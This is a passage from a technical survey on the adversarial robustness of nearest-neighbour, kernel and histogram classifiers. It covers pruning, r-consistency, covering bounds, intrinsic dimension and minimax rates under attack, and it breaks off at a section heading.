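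For nearest-neighbour classifiers, metric learning is an alternative to pruning that keeps every training point. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) learns a distance that varies across the input space, and proves that changing the input by s alters its distance to any stored example by at most κs, for a known constant κ. The triangle-inequality certificate for 1-NN therefore still holds, with its radius divided by κ. Training aims to enlarge the certified radius at the stored examples. For larger k, the paper's condition is stricter than necessary because it requires the set of k neighbours, not just the majority label, to stay the same.

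Nearest-prototype classifiers are another alternative. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), earlier experiments found some of them fairly robust without adversarial training. Successful attacks on those classifiers tended to produce recognisable blends of the two classes instead of arbitrary noise.

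## Which local methods stay robust as data grow

Pruning made k-NN more robust on nine data sets, but those results don't show whether a pruned classifier approaches the best possible one as data grow. Statisticians call a method consistent if its accuracy approaches the Bayes-optimal accuracy as the training set grows. In 2020, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri defined a counterpart for attacks, called r-consistency. A method is r-consistent if, for every distribution and every γ between 0 and r, its astuteness at radius r − γ is very likely, with enough data, to be at least the highest possible astuteness at radius r, minus an arbitrarily small margin.

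The allowance γ is needed because a finite sample does not determine the boundary exactly. Suppose positive inputs lie on one line segment and equally common negative inputs lie on a parallel segment exactly 2r away. An attacker can move opposite points to the same place on the midline, so no classifier has an astuteness above one half at radius r. The 1-NN boundary zigzags around the midline, and the astuteness of 1-NN at radius r stays below one half by a margin that does not vanish as data grow. At any smaller radius, the zigzags eventually become too small to matter, and astuteness approaches 100%.

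### From accuracy to robustness

k-NN, kernel and histogram classifiers are all weight functions. Let wᵢ(x) be the weight of the i-th stored example in the vote on input x, with the weights adding up to 1. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that a weight function is consistent if three conditions hold for a random input X:

- The total weight of the examples further than a from X shrinks to zero, for every distance a above zero.
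- The largest single weight shrinks to zero, so that the vote averages out noisy labels.
- No group of examples has, on average, more than a constant multiple of its fair share of influence. Formally, E[Σ wᵢ(X) f(xᵢ)] ≤ c · E[f(X)] for some constant c and every non-negative function f with a finite mean.

In k-NN, the distant examples lose their weight if k/n shrinks to zero, and the largest weight, 1/k, vanishes if k grows without limit.

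Stone's conditions concern inputs that the distribution produces. An attacker can choose other inputs, including points where data never occur. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri therefore require distant examples to lose their weight over a whole ball around X. For every pair of distances a < b,

E[ sup over x′ within a of X of Σ wᵢ(x′) · 1(‖xᵢ − x′‖ > b) ] → 0.

The supremum means that the attacker can move X to the point within distance a where distant examples have the most weight. Even there, the examples more than b away must have almost no weight.

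This condition is enough for r-consistency if the data are r-separated. Suppose an attacker moves a positive input by at most r − γ. Every negative example was more than 2r from the original input, so it is still more than r + γ from the changed one. With a = r − γ and b = r, the condition makes the total weight of the negative examples tend to zero, so the prediction stays positive. Stone's other two conditions are unnecessary here because nearby examples all have the same label, so there is no noise to average out and even 1-NN is robust.

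### Accurate methods that remain fragile

A histogram classifier can approach perfect accuracy and still be easy to attack. In an example from the 2020 paper, positive inputs are uniform on [0, 1/4) and negative inputs are uniform on (1/2, 1]. The classes are 0.25 apart, so some classifier has 100% astuteness at radius 0.1. The histogram starts with the cell [0, 1], and repeated halving soon produces the cell [0.25, 0.5). No examples fall in this cell, so it takes the default label, negative.

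An attacker can push any positive input above 0.15 into the empty cell. These make up 40% of the positive inputs, so if the classes are equally common, astuteness cannot exceed 0.8, however much data the histogram is trained on. Changing the default label to positive would instead expose the negative inputs below 0.6 and limit astuteness to 0.9. 1-NN avoids the problem by placing its decision boundary near the middle of the gap between the classes.

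Whether a kernel classifier stays robust as data grow depends on how fast its weights fall with distance. The classifier weights an example at distance D in proportion to K(D/h), where h is the bandwidth. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved that it is r-consistent on r-separated data if h shrinks to zero and, for every c above 1, K(cx)/K(x) approaches zero as x grows. Kernels that decay faster than any inverse power meet the condition on K. With the Gaussian kernel, K(x) = exp(−x²), doubling x from 3 to 6 divides the weight by more than 500 billion. With K(x) = 1/x², doubling the distance always divides the weight by four, so a smaller bandwidth does not reduce the relative influence of distant examples.

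To show that some such condition is needed, they used a truncated kernel, K(x) = exp(−min(|x|, 0.2)²), which stops falling at x = 0.2. In their example, 10% of the data are negative examples at −1 and the rest are positive examples at 1. When h is small, every stored example has the same weight at −0.7, so the majority label wins and an attacker can flip the label of a negative input by moving it 0.3. Contrary to their claim, this classifier isn't accurate even without an attacker, because the positive examples still outweigh the negative ones at −1 itself, by 0.9 × e^(−0.04) ≈ 0.86 to 0.1.

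The example works with a different kernel, K(x) = 1/(1 + x²), with 2% of the data at −1 and 98% at 1. As h shrinks, the classifier labels both points correctly. At −0.7, however, the ratio of negative to positive votes approaches 0.02/0.3² ≈ 0.22 to 0.98/1.7² ≈ 0.34, so the classifier predicts positive. The boundary approaches −0.75, which gives the negative examples a robustness radius of 0.25, compared with 1 under 1-NN.

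Noisy labels can also leave an accurate method vulnerable to adversarial examples, even if it uses many neighbours. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) studies a version of k-NN that weights each neighbour by an inverse power of its distance. The weight becomes infinite as the input approaches a stored example, so the classifier reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones. If k grows at a suitable rate, accuracy still approaches the Bayes-optimal accuracy because each mislabelled example affects only a tiny region.

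Those regions are nevertheless everywhere. If η is strictly between 0 and 1 at every point, any ball eventually contains stored examples with both labels, and the classifier outputs both labels inside it. Astuteness therefore tends to zero at every radius. Even letting k grow much faster than log n, the threshold for ordinary k-NN, does not protect a method with such unequal weights. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the weakness may be general among methods that fit their training labels exactly. They cite a related 2026 result by Peng and Yang, who showed that exact fitting can be suboptimal even under small attacks.

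### Pruning first

Adversarial pruning creates the separation that these guarantees require. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved that pruning followed by k-NN is r-consistent for every distribution with two labels, provided that k/n shrinks to zero. The same holds for pruning followed by a kernel classifier whose kernel decays fast enough and whose bandwidth shrinks to zero. In the oscillating example, where unpruned k-NN can end up with an astuteness of zero, the pruned version approaches the best possible value, about one half.

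The proof compares what pruning keeps with what any classifier could achieve:

1. Two training examples with different labels and a distance of at most 2r cannot both be astute at radius r. No classifier is therefore astute on more training examples than pruning keeps.
2. This limit also applies to the r-optimal classifier. With enough data, its astuteness on the training set is close to its astuteness on the distribution, so the share of examples that pruning keeps is at least about the highest possible astuteness.
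3. The remaining examples are r-separated. The argument about distant weights then shows that the new classifier is astute at radius r − γ on nearly all of them.
4. A finite number of balls of radius γ covers nearly the whole distribution. A new input in the same ball as a remaining example is at most 2γ from it, so the classifier is robust there at radius r − 3γ. With enough data, the labels in these balls occur in nearly the same proportions as in the distribution.

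Since γ can be arbitrarily small, this proves r-consistency. The proof requires deleting as few examples as possible, so it does not cover the greedy approximation for three or more labels. Pruning would also make the exact-fitting version of k-NN r-consistent, because that version gives weight only to the k nearest examples.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested these predictions on the two-dimensional Halfmoon data, using exact ℓ∞ attacks. The histogram's cells are squares, so an exact attack on it only has to check whether a cell with the wrong label lies within the attack radius. In the noisy version, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 and pruned with r = 0.1. The last two columns show the astuteness that each method approached as the training set grew.

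| Data | Attack radius | 1-NN | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise or pruning | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| With noise and pruning | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Without noise, more data made the histogram less robust. Its cells shrank until an attacker could move nearly every positive input into an empty cell, which has the negative label by default. Negative inputs were still classified correctly in those cells, which explains why astuteness settled near one half. Noise probably helped by scattering examples around the two shapes, leaving fewer empty cells there.

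The value of 0.8 for pruned 1-NN is harder to interpret. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri plotted it against ordinary accuracy rather than the highest possible astuteness, so the experiment shows that astuteness levels off but not that it reaches the optimum. They could have estimated that optimum from the share of examples that survived pruning.

### Kernels without a fixed radius

A kernel classifier can also approach the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier, which has no fixed radius and needs no pruning. In 2021, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved that it does so under four conditions:

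- K decreases with distance and has a finite integral over the whole space.
- The bandwidth h shrinks to zero, but n · h^d grows without limit, where d is the number of dimensions.
- K(cx)/K(x) approaches zero as x grows, for every c above 1.
- (n/log n) · K(x/h) grows without limit, for every distance x.

The last condition serves the same purpose as the log n threshold for k-NN. An attacker can move an input into a gap between the classes, far from all the data. There, if the bandwidth is small, a fast-decaying kernel gives nearly all the weight to the single nearest example, whose label may be wrong. The bandwidth must therefore shrink slowly enough that many examples contribute to the vote.

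For a Gaussian kernel, the bandwidth h has to shrink more slowly than 1/√(ln n), which is about 0.27 for a million examples. In two dimensions, ordinary accuracy requires only that h shrink more slowly than 1/√n, which is 0.001 for the same number of examples. Both figures ignore constants, and the four conditions are sufficient but may not all be necessary. Histograms also fail to approach this target, because they still have no sensible label for empty cells.

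The 2021 paper compares an exponential kernel, K(x) = exp(−x), with a polynomial one, K(x) = 1/(1 + x²). Positive inputs lie on a circle of radius 1, and negative inputs on an off-centre circle of radius 0.2 inside it. The gap between the circles varies from 0.3 to 1.3, so the appropriate robustness radius varies too. One label in five is wrong, which limits accuracy to 80%.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri measured astuteness over reduced versions of the region V_x, with κ set to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. With the exponential kernel, astuteness approached 0.8 for all three values, though more slowly for larger regions. With the polynomial kernel, accuracy appeared to converge but astuteness did not, and it was lower for larger regions.

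This agrees with the theory but does not isolate the effect of the decay rate. The classifiers used different bandwidths: with 1,000 examples, about 0.038 for the exponential kernel and 0.010 for the polynomial kernel. In two dimensions, the polynomial kernel also has an infinite integral, so it breaks the first condition as well as the decay condition. Each result is an average over three trials of 20 test inputs, which leaves a sampling error of about five percentage points.

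### How far the algorithm is to blame

For separated data, these results support Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's view that the fragility of non-parametric methods comes mostly from their training algorithms. On the noiseless half-moons, 1-NN became fully astute while the histogram lost astuteness, so the difference cannot come from the data, which were the same for both.

Whether the conclusion extends to real data depends on how far apart real classes are. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels in four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from a subset of the ImageNet classes).

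| Data set | Usual attack radius | Smallest distance between training images with different labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images. Every distance is at least three times the attack radius, and a classifier can be astute on all the images whenever the distances exceed twice that radius. Yang and colleagues therefore blame current training methods for the loss of accuracy in robust neural networks. Tsipras and colleagues had argued the opposite using an artificial distribution on which every highly accurate classifier is fragile. Most of its features follow overlapping normal distributions, so it lacks the separation that Yang and colleagues found in images.

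These measurements describe samples, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that classes may lie closer together in the underlying distributions. The choice of metric also matters. Two images are far apart in ℓ∞ if a single pixel value differs greatly, so separation in this norm is a weak requirement. After PCA, for example, pruning with r = 0.1 had to remove about 4% of the Fashion-MNIST images in classes 0 and 6. Separation in ℓ∞ alone also does not guarantee robustness for a classifier that votes by Euclidean distance.

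Where classes overlap, part of the loss is unavoidable, even for a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution. Zhang and colleagues explain this by considering a small region in which η crosses one half. A classifier that uses one label throughout the region makes extra errors on one side of the crossing, while one that uses both labels exposes inputs near its boundary to attack. For example, if inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and η(x) = x, the highest possible astuteness at radius 0.1 is 64%, which is 11 points below the best possible accuracy of 75%.

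The guarantees also don't specify how much data is enough, and the proofs rely on having examples in every ball of a cover. In ℓ∞, covering the unit square takes 25 balls of radius 0.1, but covering a 25-dimensional unit cube takes about 3 × 10¹⁷. Real data may occupy only a small part of such a cube, but Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri did not test this, because both of their experiments used artificial data in the plane.

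Although pruned k-NN is r-consistent, it did worse than three of its four competitors on a small real data set. Zhang and colleagues classified 569 breast tumours as benign or malignant from three measurements, rescaled to between 0 and 1. They designed every classifier for a radius of 0.08 and averaged its test error over 17 attack radii from 0 to 0.08. The mean error was 8.9% for pruned k-NN, 9.6% for the robust 1-NN of Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 6.4% for Zhang and colleagues' own local polynomial classifier, and 6.8% and 7.0% for two neural networks with adversarial training.

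## How data density and dimension affect robustness

The guarantees for pruned and separated data hold once nearly every input has a training example nearby. The number of examples needed depends on the gap between the classes and the dimension of the data.

### The covering bound

Suppose differently labelled inputs are always at least 2s apart, and every input has a training example with the same label within distance t. If an attacker moves an input by ε, that example is at most t + ε away, while every example with another label is at least 2s − ε away. The 1-NN prediction cannot change as long as t + ε < 2s − ε, so

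robustness radius ≥ s − t/2.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved this in 2018 as a limit on t. They assumed that the labels have no noise and that the classifier uses the same distance measure that limits the attacker.

In one dimension, the bound can be exact. Suppose the input is at 0, the nearest example with the same label is at −t, and the nearest example with a different label is at 2s. The decision boundary is then at the midpoint of the two examples, s − t/2. Once t reaches 2s, the bound gives no guarantee, because 1-NN may misclassify even unchanged inputs.

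Halving t halves the gap between the guaranteed radius and s. In m dimensions, however, covering the same region with balls of half the radius takes about 2ᵐ times as many. The last two columns give the number of training examples relative to the first row.

| Covering distance t | Guaranteed radius | Examples, m = 2 | Examples, m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.5s | 1 | 1 |
| s/2 | 0.75s | 4 | about a million |
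| s/4 | 0.875s | 16 | about a trillion |

These figures assume well-placed examples, but random examples leave gaps. Prach and Lampert (2024) account for these gaps in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. They assume that inputs lie in the unit cube [0, 1]ᵈ and that some classifier is fully robust to ℓ∞ changes of size δ, so the classes are at least 2δ apart. Under these assumptions, 1-NN with 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉ᵈ random training examples has an average astuteness of at least 99% at radius δ/2.

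The 37 comes from an argument that divides the cube into ⌈1/δ⌉ᵈ cells with sides of at most δ. An input that shares a cell with a training example has t ≤ δ, so the covering bound gives δ − δ/2. This guarantee can fail if a new input falls in a cell with no training examples. For a cell of probability p, the chance that none of the n training examples fall in it but the new input does is p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most about 1/(en). The sum over all cells is at most 1/(37e), just under 1%.

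For MNIST, where training images with different labels are at least 0.737 apart in ℓ∞, δ is about 0.37 and the formula requires more than 10³⁷⁵ images, but the training set has only 60,000. The required number is so large because the formula allows for data that fill all 784 dimensions, and handwritten digits occupy far fewer.

### Intrinsic dimension

Local intrinsic dimension measures how many dimensions the data occupy around a given point, using the rate at which neighbours accumulate with distance. Let F(r) be the probability that a random example lies within r of the point. If the data are spread evenly over an m-dimensional surface, F(r) grows like rᵐ, so doubling the radius multiplies the expected number of neighbours by 2ᵐ. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, who use the quantity to detect adversarial inputs,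 define it as

ℓ = limit of r · F′(r)/F(r) as r shrinks to zero.

For evenly spread data ℓ equals m, but in general it need not be a whole number.

Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proved that 1-NN becomes easier to subvert as intrinsic dimensionality rises, because the expected amount of noise needed to turn a test point's k-th nearest neighbour into its nearest one shrinks.

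A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Near the test point F(r) is roughly proportional to r^ℓ, and the k-th of n neighbours lies about where F(r) = k/n. The nearest neighbour is therefore about k^(−1/ℓ) times as far away as the k-th. To take its place, the k-th neighbour has to cover a share

1 − k^(−1/ℓ) ≈ (ln k)/ℓ

of its distance to the test point, where the approximation is for large ℓ. For the hundredth neighbour this gives:

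| Local intrinsic dimension ℓ | Share of the distance to cover |
|---|---|
| 2 | 90% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 20 | 21% |
| 50 | 9% |

In two dimensions, the nearest neighbour is one-tenth as far from the query point as the hundredth neighbour. In 50 dimensions it is only 9% closer, so moving the query point slightly is enough to change the order of its neighbours.

This calculation moves the stored example, whereas an attacker at test time moves the input. The answer is nearly the same if the directions from the input to its nearest and k-th nearest neighbours are at right angles, as random directions in high dimensions roughly are. Moving the input straight towards the k-th neighbour then makes that neighbour the nearest after a fraction (1 − k^(−2/ℓ))/2 of the original distance between them, which is 8.4% for k = 100 and ℓ = 50.

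*An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (Furon, 2020) assumes that the distances from the test point to the stored examples are independent draws from a single distribution F, that F follows a power law near zero, and that n grows while k stays fixed. The proof does not consider labels, and making the k-th neighbour the nearest changes a 1-NN prediction only if its label differs from that of the original nearest neighbour.

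The result therefore does not contradict the covering bound. When the classes are separated, the rank k of the closest example from another class grows in proportion to n instead of staying fixed. If the power law held that far out, the share of the distance to cover would approach one half, which is s out of 2s, but very slowly in high dimensions. With ℓ = 20, the closest example from another class would have to be about the ten-billionth neighbour before the share reached 45%.

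Amsaleg and colleagues reported experiments on synthetic and real data alongside the theorem. Their later paper, *High intrinsic dimensionality facilitates adversarial attack* (2021), recasts the problem as retrieval, where the attacker changes which stored items a search returns. According to one of its theorems, any change slightly larger than the formula's value is sure to succeed. Furon, a co-author, found that such a change succeeds only with a certain probability. As n grows, the share of the distance needed to promote the k-th neighbour to first place converges to 1 − B^(1/ℓ), where B is a random variable with a Beta(1, k − 1) distribution. For k = 100, a change of exactly the size given by the formula succeeds with probability 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. With ℓ = 50, a 95% chance of success requires about 14% of the distance, rather than the 9% given by the formula.

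Furon compared this distribution with neighbour distances in six large collections, four of them with a billion points each, and found a close fit. The intrinsic dimension ℓ differed widely between collections. It was often above 30 for ImageNet and CIFAR images, described by 2,048 features from a neural network, and often below 5 for three other collections whose points had about 100 coordinates.

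In those three collections, the model underestimated the change needed to make the hundredth neighbour the nearest, probably because some queries have near-duplicates or genuine matches among the stored items that are much closer than the power law predicts. All of these tests used measured distances and did not attack a classifier, so they support the geometry but don't show how often a label would change. Even such tests are unusual, as Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) note in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that researchers have rarely tested the assumptions behind high-dimensional explanations of adversarial examples.

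### Data on a surface

An attacker can move a data point in dimensions that the data do not occupy. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell model each class as a smooth m-dimensional surface in a d-dimensional space, and let the attacker move a point up to ε off the surface in any direction. A robust classifier must therefore classify every point correctly in a d-dimensional tube of radius ε around each surface.

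1-NN handles the extra dimensions well if it uses Euclidean distance. If all the data lie on flat sheets, with zeros in the unused coordinates, a change to those coordinates adds the same amount to the squared distance to every stored example, so it cannot affect which one is nearest. More generally, when examples cover a surface densely, their Voronoi cells are long and thin and extend at right angles to the surface, so an input can move far off the surface and stay in the same cell.

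For two parallel sheets 2s apart, the covering bound is too cautious. An input that has moved ε straight towards the other sheet is at most √(ε² + t²) from an example on its own sheet and at least 2s − ε from any on the other. Away from the edges of the sheets, this gives a radius of

s − t²/(4s).

With t = s, the guaranteed radius is 0.75s, compared with 0.5s from the general bound. The gaps between training examples reduce the radius less here because they are perpendicular to the direction of the attack.

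Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare 1-NN with an idealised form of adversarial training, a ball-based method that is correct within s of each training example but may predict anything elsewhere. Its guaranteed radius is in general s − t, so gaps in the data reduce it by twice as much as they reduce 1-NN's. To be robust at radius s/2 on parallel sheets, 1-NN needs t ≤ 1.41s and the ball-based method needs t ≤ 0.87s. The ball-based method then needs about 2.7 times as many examples as 1-NN when the dimension m is 2, and about 18,000 times as many when m is 20. They prove that this ratio is at least 2^(m/2) at every radius below s.

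The reason is that balls fill very little of the tube. When a regular grid of balls covers a two-dimensional sheet in d dimensions, the balls fill at most π/d of the tube by the paper's formula, or 0.4% when d is 784.

This comparison is between guarantees, and a real network may do better than the idealised method because it does not behave arbitrarily outside the balls it trained on. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested this with two planes a distance of 2 apart, training networks on adversarial examples within a radius of 1. The training grids had 450, 1,682 and 6,498 points for t = 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so each step was close to the fourfold increase expected for m = 2. More points made the networks more robust, but adding empty dimensions made them less so. Even with the densest grid, the networks were less robust than 1-NN, which made no errors with 450 points.

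The layout of this experiment favours 1-NN. Both planes use the same grid, so every training point is directly opposite one of the other class, and the 1-NN boundary lies exactly halfway between the planes. If the points did not line up, the formula for parallel sheets would guarantee a radius of only 0.75 at t = 1.

A later paper, *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, proves that a larger gap between the dimension of the input space and that of the data makes ordinarily trained two-layer neural networks easier to attack by moving inputs off the surface on which the data lies, but leaves their accuracy unchanged.

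### The MNIST test

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared a nearest-neighbour classifier with two neural networks on MNIST, one trained normally and one trained on adversarial examples with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. They attacked each network with an iterated gradient method and tested the nearest-neighbour classifier on the same images. On images made against the adversarially trained network, that network and the nearest-neighbour classifier were about equally accurate up to a radius of 0.3. At 0.5, the network's accuracy was 0% and the nearest-neighbour classifier's was 78%.

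The 78% does not measure astuteness, because the attack targeted a different classifier. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell then attacked the nearest-neighbour classifier directly, repeatedly finding the input's nearest neighbours and moving the input away from those with the right label and towards the others. The resulting images fooled the nearest-neighbour classifier but not the adversarially trained network. The transferred images are a misleading test of 1-NN, whose astuteness on MNIST is already down to 72.94% at a radius of 0.1, according to the exact figures from Wang, Liu and colleagues given earlier.

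The two kinds of adversarial image also looked different, with those made against the nearest-neighbour classifier beginning to resemble digits of the wrong class. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell thought most people would read one of them as an 8, while the network labelled it 0 with confidence 0.91. They took this as evidence that the nearest-neighbour boundary is closer than the network's to the one people use. If they are right, some successful attacks at large radii change which digit the image shows, so a classifier that kept the original label would be wrong.

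### How close the right examples must be

Yang and colleagues measured ℓ∞ distances between classes in image data sets, which indicate how dense the training data would have to be. They measured these distances within the training sets, and also the distance D from each test image to the closest training image with another label. The covering argument guarantees the prediction at attack radius r if some training image with the right label is less than D − 2r from the test image. The last column applies this condition to the smallest D in each data set.

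| Data set | Usual attack radius r | Smallest test-to-training distance D | Right label needed within |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.812 | 0.612 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.220 | 0.158 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.110 | 0.048 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.224 | 0.214 |

The CIFAR-10 figure means that corresponding colour values in the two photographs may differ by at most 40 on a scale of 0 to 255. The limit for SVHN is 12. Most test images have a larger D, which loosens the requirement, but two different photographs of the same kind of object will rarely match this closely at every pixel.

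1-NN misclassifies an unchanged image only when the nearest training example with the right label is at least as far away as the nearest one with a wrong label. Every such error therefore identifies an image for which the training data are too sparse, however far apart the classes are.

### A robust classifier that the data do not reveal

Yang and colleagues proved that if all classes are at least 2r apart, the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier, which labels each input by its closest class, is always correct and robust at radius r. This classifier is 1-NN with every possible input stored, so the covering distance t is zero. They point out that it differs from 1-NN on any finite sample. With real training data, t can be large however far apart the classes are.

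Prach and Lampert constructed a case in which no method can find the robust classifier from the available data. With 60,000 training examples, it works as follows:

1. Each input has 23 coordinates. The first 22 are each 1 or −1 at random, which gives about 4.2 million combinations.
2. An arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination. The last coordinate is δ for positive inputs and −δ for negative ones, where δ is tiny.
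3. A classifier that reads only the sign of the last coordinate is always right, but an attacker can erase that coordinate with a change of size δ.
4. A classifier that knows the rule can ignore the last coordinate, and is then robust to every change smaller than 1.
5. The training set contains at most 1.4% of the combinations and gives no information about the others. Averaged over all possible rules, every learning method has an astuteness below 51%.

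The covering bound leads to the same conclusion about 1-NN. Inputs with different labels are at least 2 apart, so s is about 1. But a new combination also differs from every stored one in at least one coordinate, so t is at least 2 and s − t/2 is about zero.

Real images are less extreme, but Prach and Lampert found a similar pattern in CIFAR-10. They used PCA to sort the 3,072 directions in pixel space by variance. The first 16 directions contain about 72% of the variance, but a network given only those reached a test accuracy of about 43%. A network given all but the first 512 directions reached about 85%, even though the remaining directions contain only 2% of the variance.

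This is a particular problem for k-NN on raw pixels. Each direction contributes to the average squared Euclidean distance between two images in proportion to its variance, so 16 directions that carry little information about the label largely determine which images are neighbours. Weighting the informative, low-variance directions more heavily could improve accuracy, but an attacker can alter an image along those directions with very small changes.

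## How much data robust classification needs

The covering bounds in the previous section apply to classes that lie apart. For overlapping classes, statisticians measure the difficulty of learning by the minimax rate, which is defined over a set of distributions. Each method has a worst-case error, its largest expected excess error on any distribution in the set after n training examples. The minimax rate describes how the smallest worst-case error among all methods changes with n, ignoring constant factors. Establishing the rate requires proving that some method achieves it and that no method can beat it on every distribution in the set. Zhang and colleagues proved both for two labels and ℓ₂ attacks.

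### Smoothness and margin

Their class of distributions depends on two properties of the label probability η. The smoothness β limits how quickly η can change. For β up to 1, it means that some constant L satisfies

|η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖^β

for every pair of inputs. A larger β also restricts the derivatives of η. The margin exponent α limits the share of inputs whose labels are close to a coin toss:

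Pr(|η(x) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ C · t^α for every t > 0.

Suppose inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If η(x) = x, the fraction of inputs with η(x) within t of 1/2 is 2t, so α = 1. If η(x) = 1/2 + (2x − 1)|2x − 1|/4, the curve is flatter where it crosses 1/2, and the fraction is 2√t, so α = 1/2. For t = 0.01, the fractions are 2% and 20%.

Without an attacker, the best rate for the excess error in d dimensions is n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)). This rate comes from Audibert and Tsybakov's *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (2007), which studied classifiers that estimate η and then predict 1 wherever the estimate is at least one half. The paper disproved a conjecture that such classifiers generally learn more slowly than those that minimise the training error directly.

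The theory of classification under adversarial attack also assumes that the inputs fill the unit cube, with a density bounded above and away from zero. This leaves no gap between the classes, because if η is above one half in one place and below it in another, it must cross one half somewhere among the data. The rates below therefore do not apply to r-separated classes.

### Splitting the excess error

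Let E₀ be a classifier's ordinary excess error, and B_r the share of inputs that have points with both labels within distance r. The excess error under attack, E_r, measured against the Bayes-optimal error without an attacker, satisfies

½(E₀ + B_r) ≤ E_r ≤ E₀ + B_r.

The proof of this result, mentioned in an earlier section, has two cases. If the classifier gives the same label to every point within r of an input, the attacker can't change the prediction, so the excess error there is the same as without an attack. If both labels occur within r, the attacker can move the input to a point with the wrong one, so the classifier always errs. The Bayes-optimal classifier errs at most half the time on that input, so the excess error is between ½ and 1.

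For η(x) = x and r = 0.1, the Bayes-optimal classifier has E₀ = 0 and B_r = 0.2. Its excess error under attack is 0.11, which lies between the bounds of 0.1 and 0.2.

### The best rate under attack

When αβ is less than 1 and η is equally smooth in all directions, the minimax rate is

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

The first term is the rate without an attacker. The second does not depend on n, so more data cannot reduce it. For α = 1/2, β = 1 and d = 2, the sum is n^(−0.375) + r^(0.75). Ignoring constants, both terms are about 0.032 when n = 10,000 and r = 0.01. With a million examples, the first falls to 0.006 and the second is still 0.032.

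The second term would remain even if the learner knew the distribution exactly, because it includes the gap between the r-optimal classifier and the Bayes-optimal one. More data can only bring a classifier closer to the r-optimal one. Once the second term dominates, the rate no longer shows how close the classifier is to r-optimal, since the constant factor may hide that distance.

The number of dimensions affects only the exponent of the first term. In 20 dimensions, that term would fall to 0.032 only when n reached 10²², and the exponent of r would still be 0.75.

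Smoothness can also differ between directions. The first term then depends on the harmonic mean of the smoothness values, and the second, the attack term, depends on the smallest. If η has smoothness 1 in one direction and 3 in the other, the first term at n = 10,000 improves from 0.032 to 0.016, but the attack term does not change because an attacker can always choose the roughest direction.

### Erasing a region or paying for its boundary

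The attack term comes from small regions where the more likely label changes. Suppose η is slightly above one half along a line, except in a dip of width h, where it falls slightly below. Smoothness limits the dip's depth to about h^β.

Labelling the dip positive, like its surroundings, adds about h · h^β = h^(β+1) in extra error. Keeping it as a negative region adds about r, because inputs within r of its boundary become vulnerable to attack. Every classifier therefore incurs extra error of at least about the smaller of h^(β+1) and r. The two are equal when h = r^(1/(β+1)), and for narrower dips, labelling the dip positive adds less error.

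The hardest distribution has as many dips of this width as the margin condition allows. M dips cover a total width of Mh, where η is within about h^β of one half. The condition limits this width to about h^(αβ), so M is at most about h^(αβ−1). The total loss Mr is then r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)), which is the attack term. In the example with r = 0.01, there are about three dips, each 0.1 wide and adding 0.01 to the loss. In two dimensions, the dips become strips across the square.

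When αβ is greater than 1, the margin condition rules out large numbers of narrow dips. A single ordinary boundary still adds about r, so the attack term becomes linear in r. At r = 0.01, it is 0.01 instead of 0.032. When αβ = 1, the term is also linear if β is at most 1, but if β is greater than 1, a distribution can have dips at every scale, each adding about r, and the term becomes r · log(e/r).

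### A classifier that reaches the rate

Zhang and colleagues proved that their local polynomial classifier achieves these rates. It fits a polynomial to the labels in each cell and predicts 1 wherever the polynomial is at least one half. The best cell width is the larger of n^(−1/(2β+d)) and r^(1/(β+1)). The second quantity is the width at which a dip is no longer worth keeping. With a million examples in the two-dimensional case, the first is about 0.03 and the second 0.1, so the best cells are about three times as wide as they would be without an attacker. Choosing the width by validation under attack doesn't require knowledge of α or β, and still achieves the rate if αβ is less than d.

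The proof does not cover k-NN. It uses the fact that a polynomial of degree p crosses one half at most p times on almost any line through a cell, which limits how much boundary the attacker can reach. The walls of order-k cells have no such simple limit. In simulations with 200 to 600 examples, the local polynomial classifier had a lower error than pruned k-NN and the robust 1-NN at small and moderate attack radii, and it remained competitive at larger radii.

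Predicting a number requires less extra smoothing than predicting a label, because moving an input slightly changes a smooth estimate only slightly but can flip a label. For squared error under attack, Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, found a minimax rate of r^(2 min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d)). Their estimator needs a width of order r, instead of the r^(1/(β+1)) needed for classification. With β = 1, d = 2 and 10,000 examples, the attack term starts to dominate the rate at r = 0.1, compared with 0.01 for classification.

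### The price of ordinary accuracy

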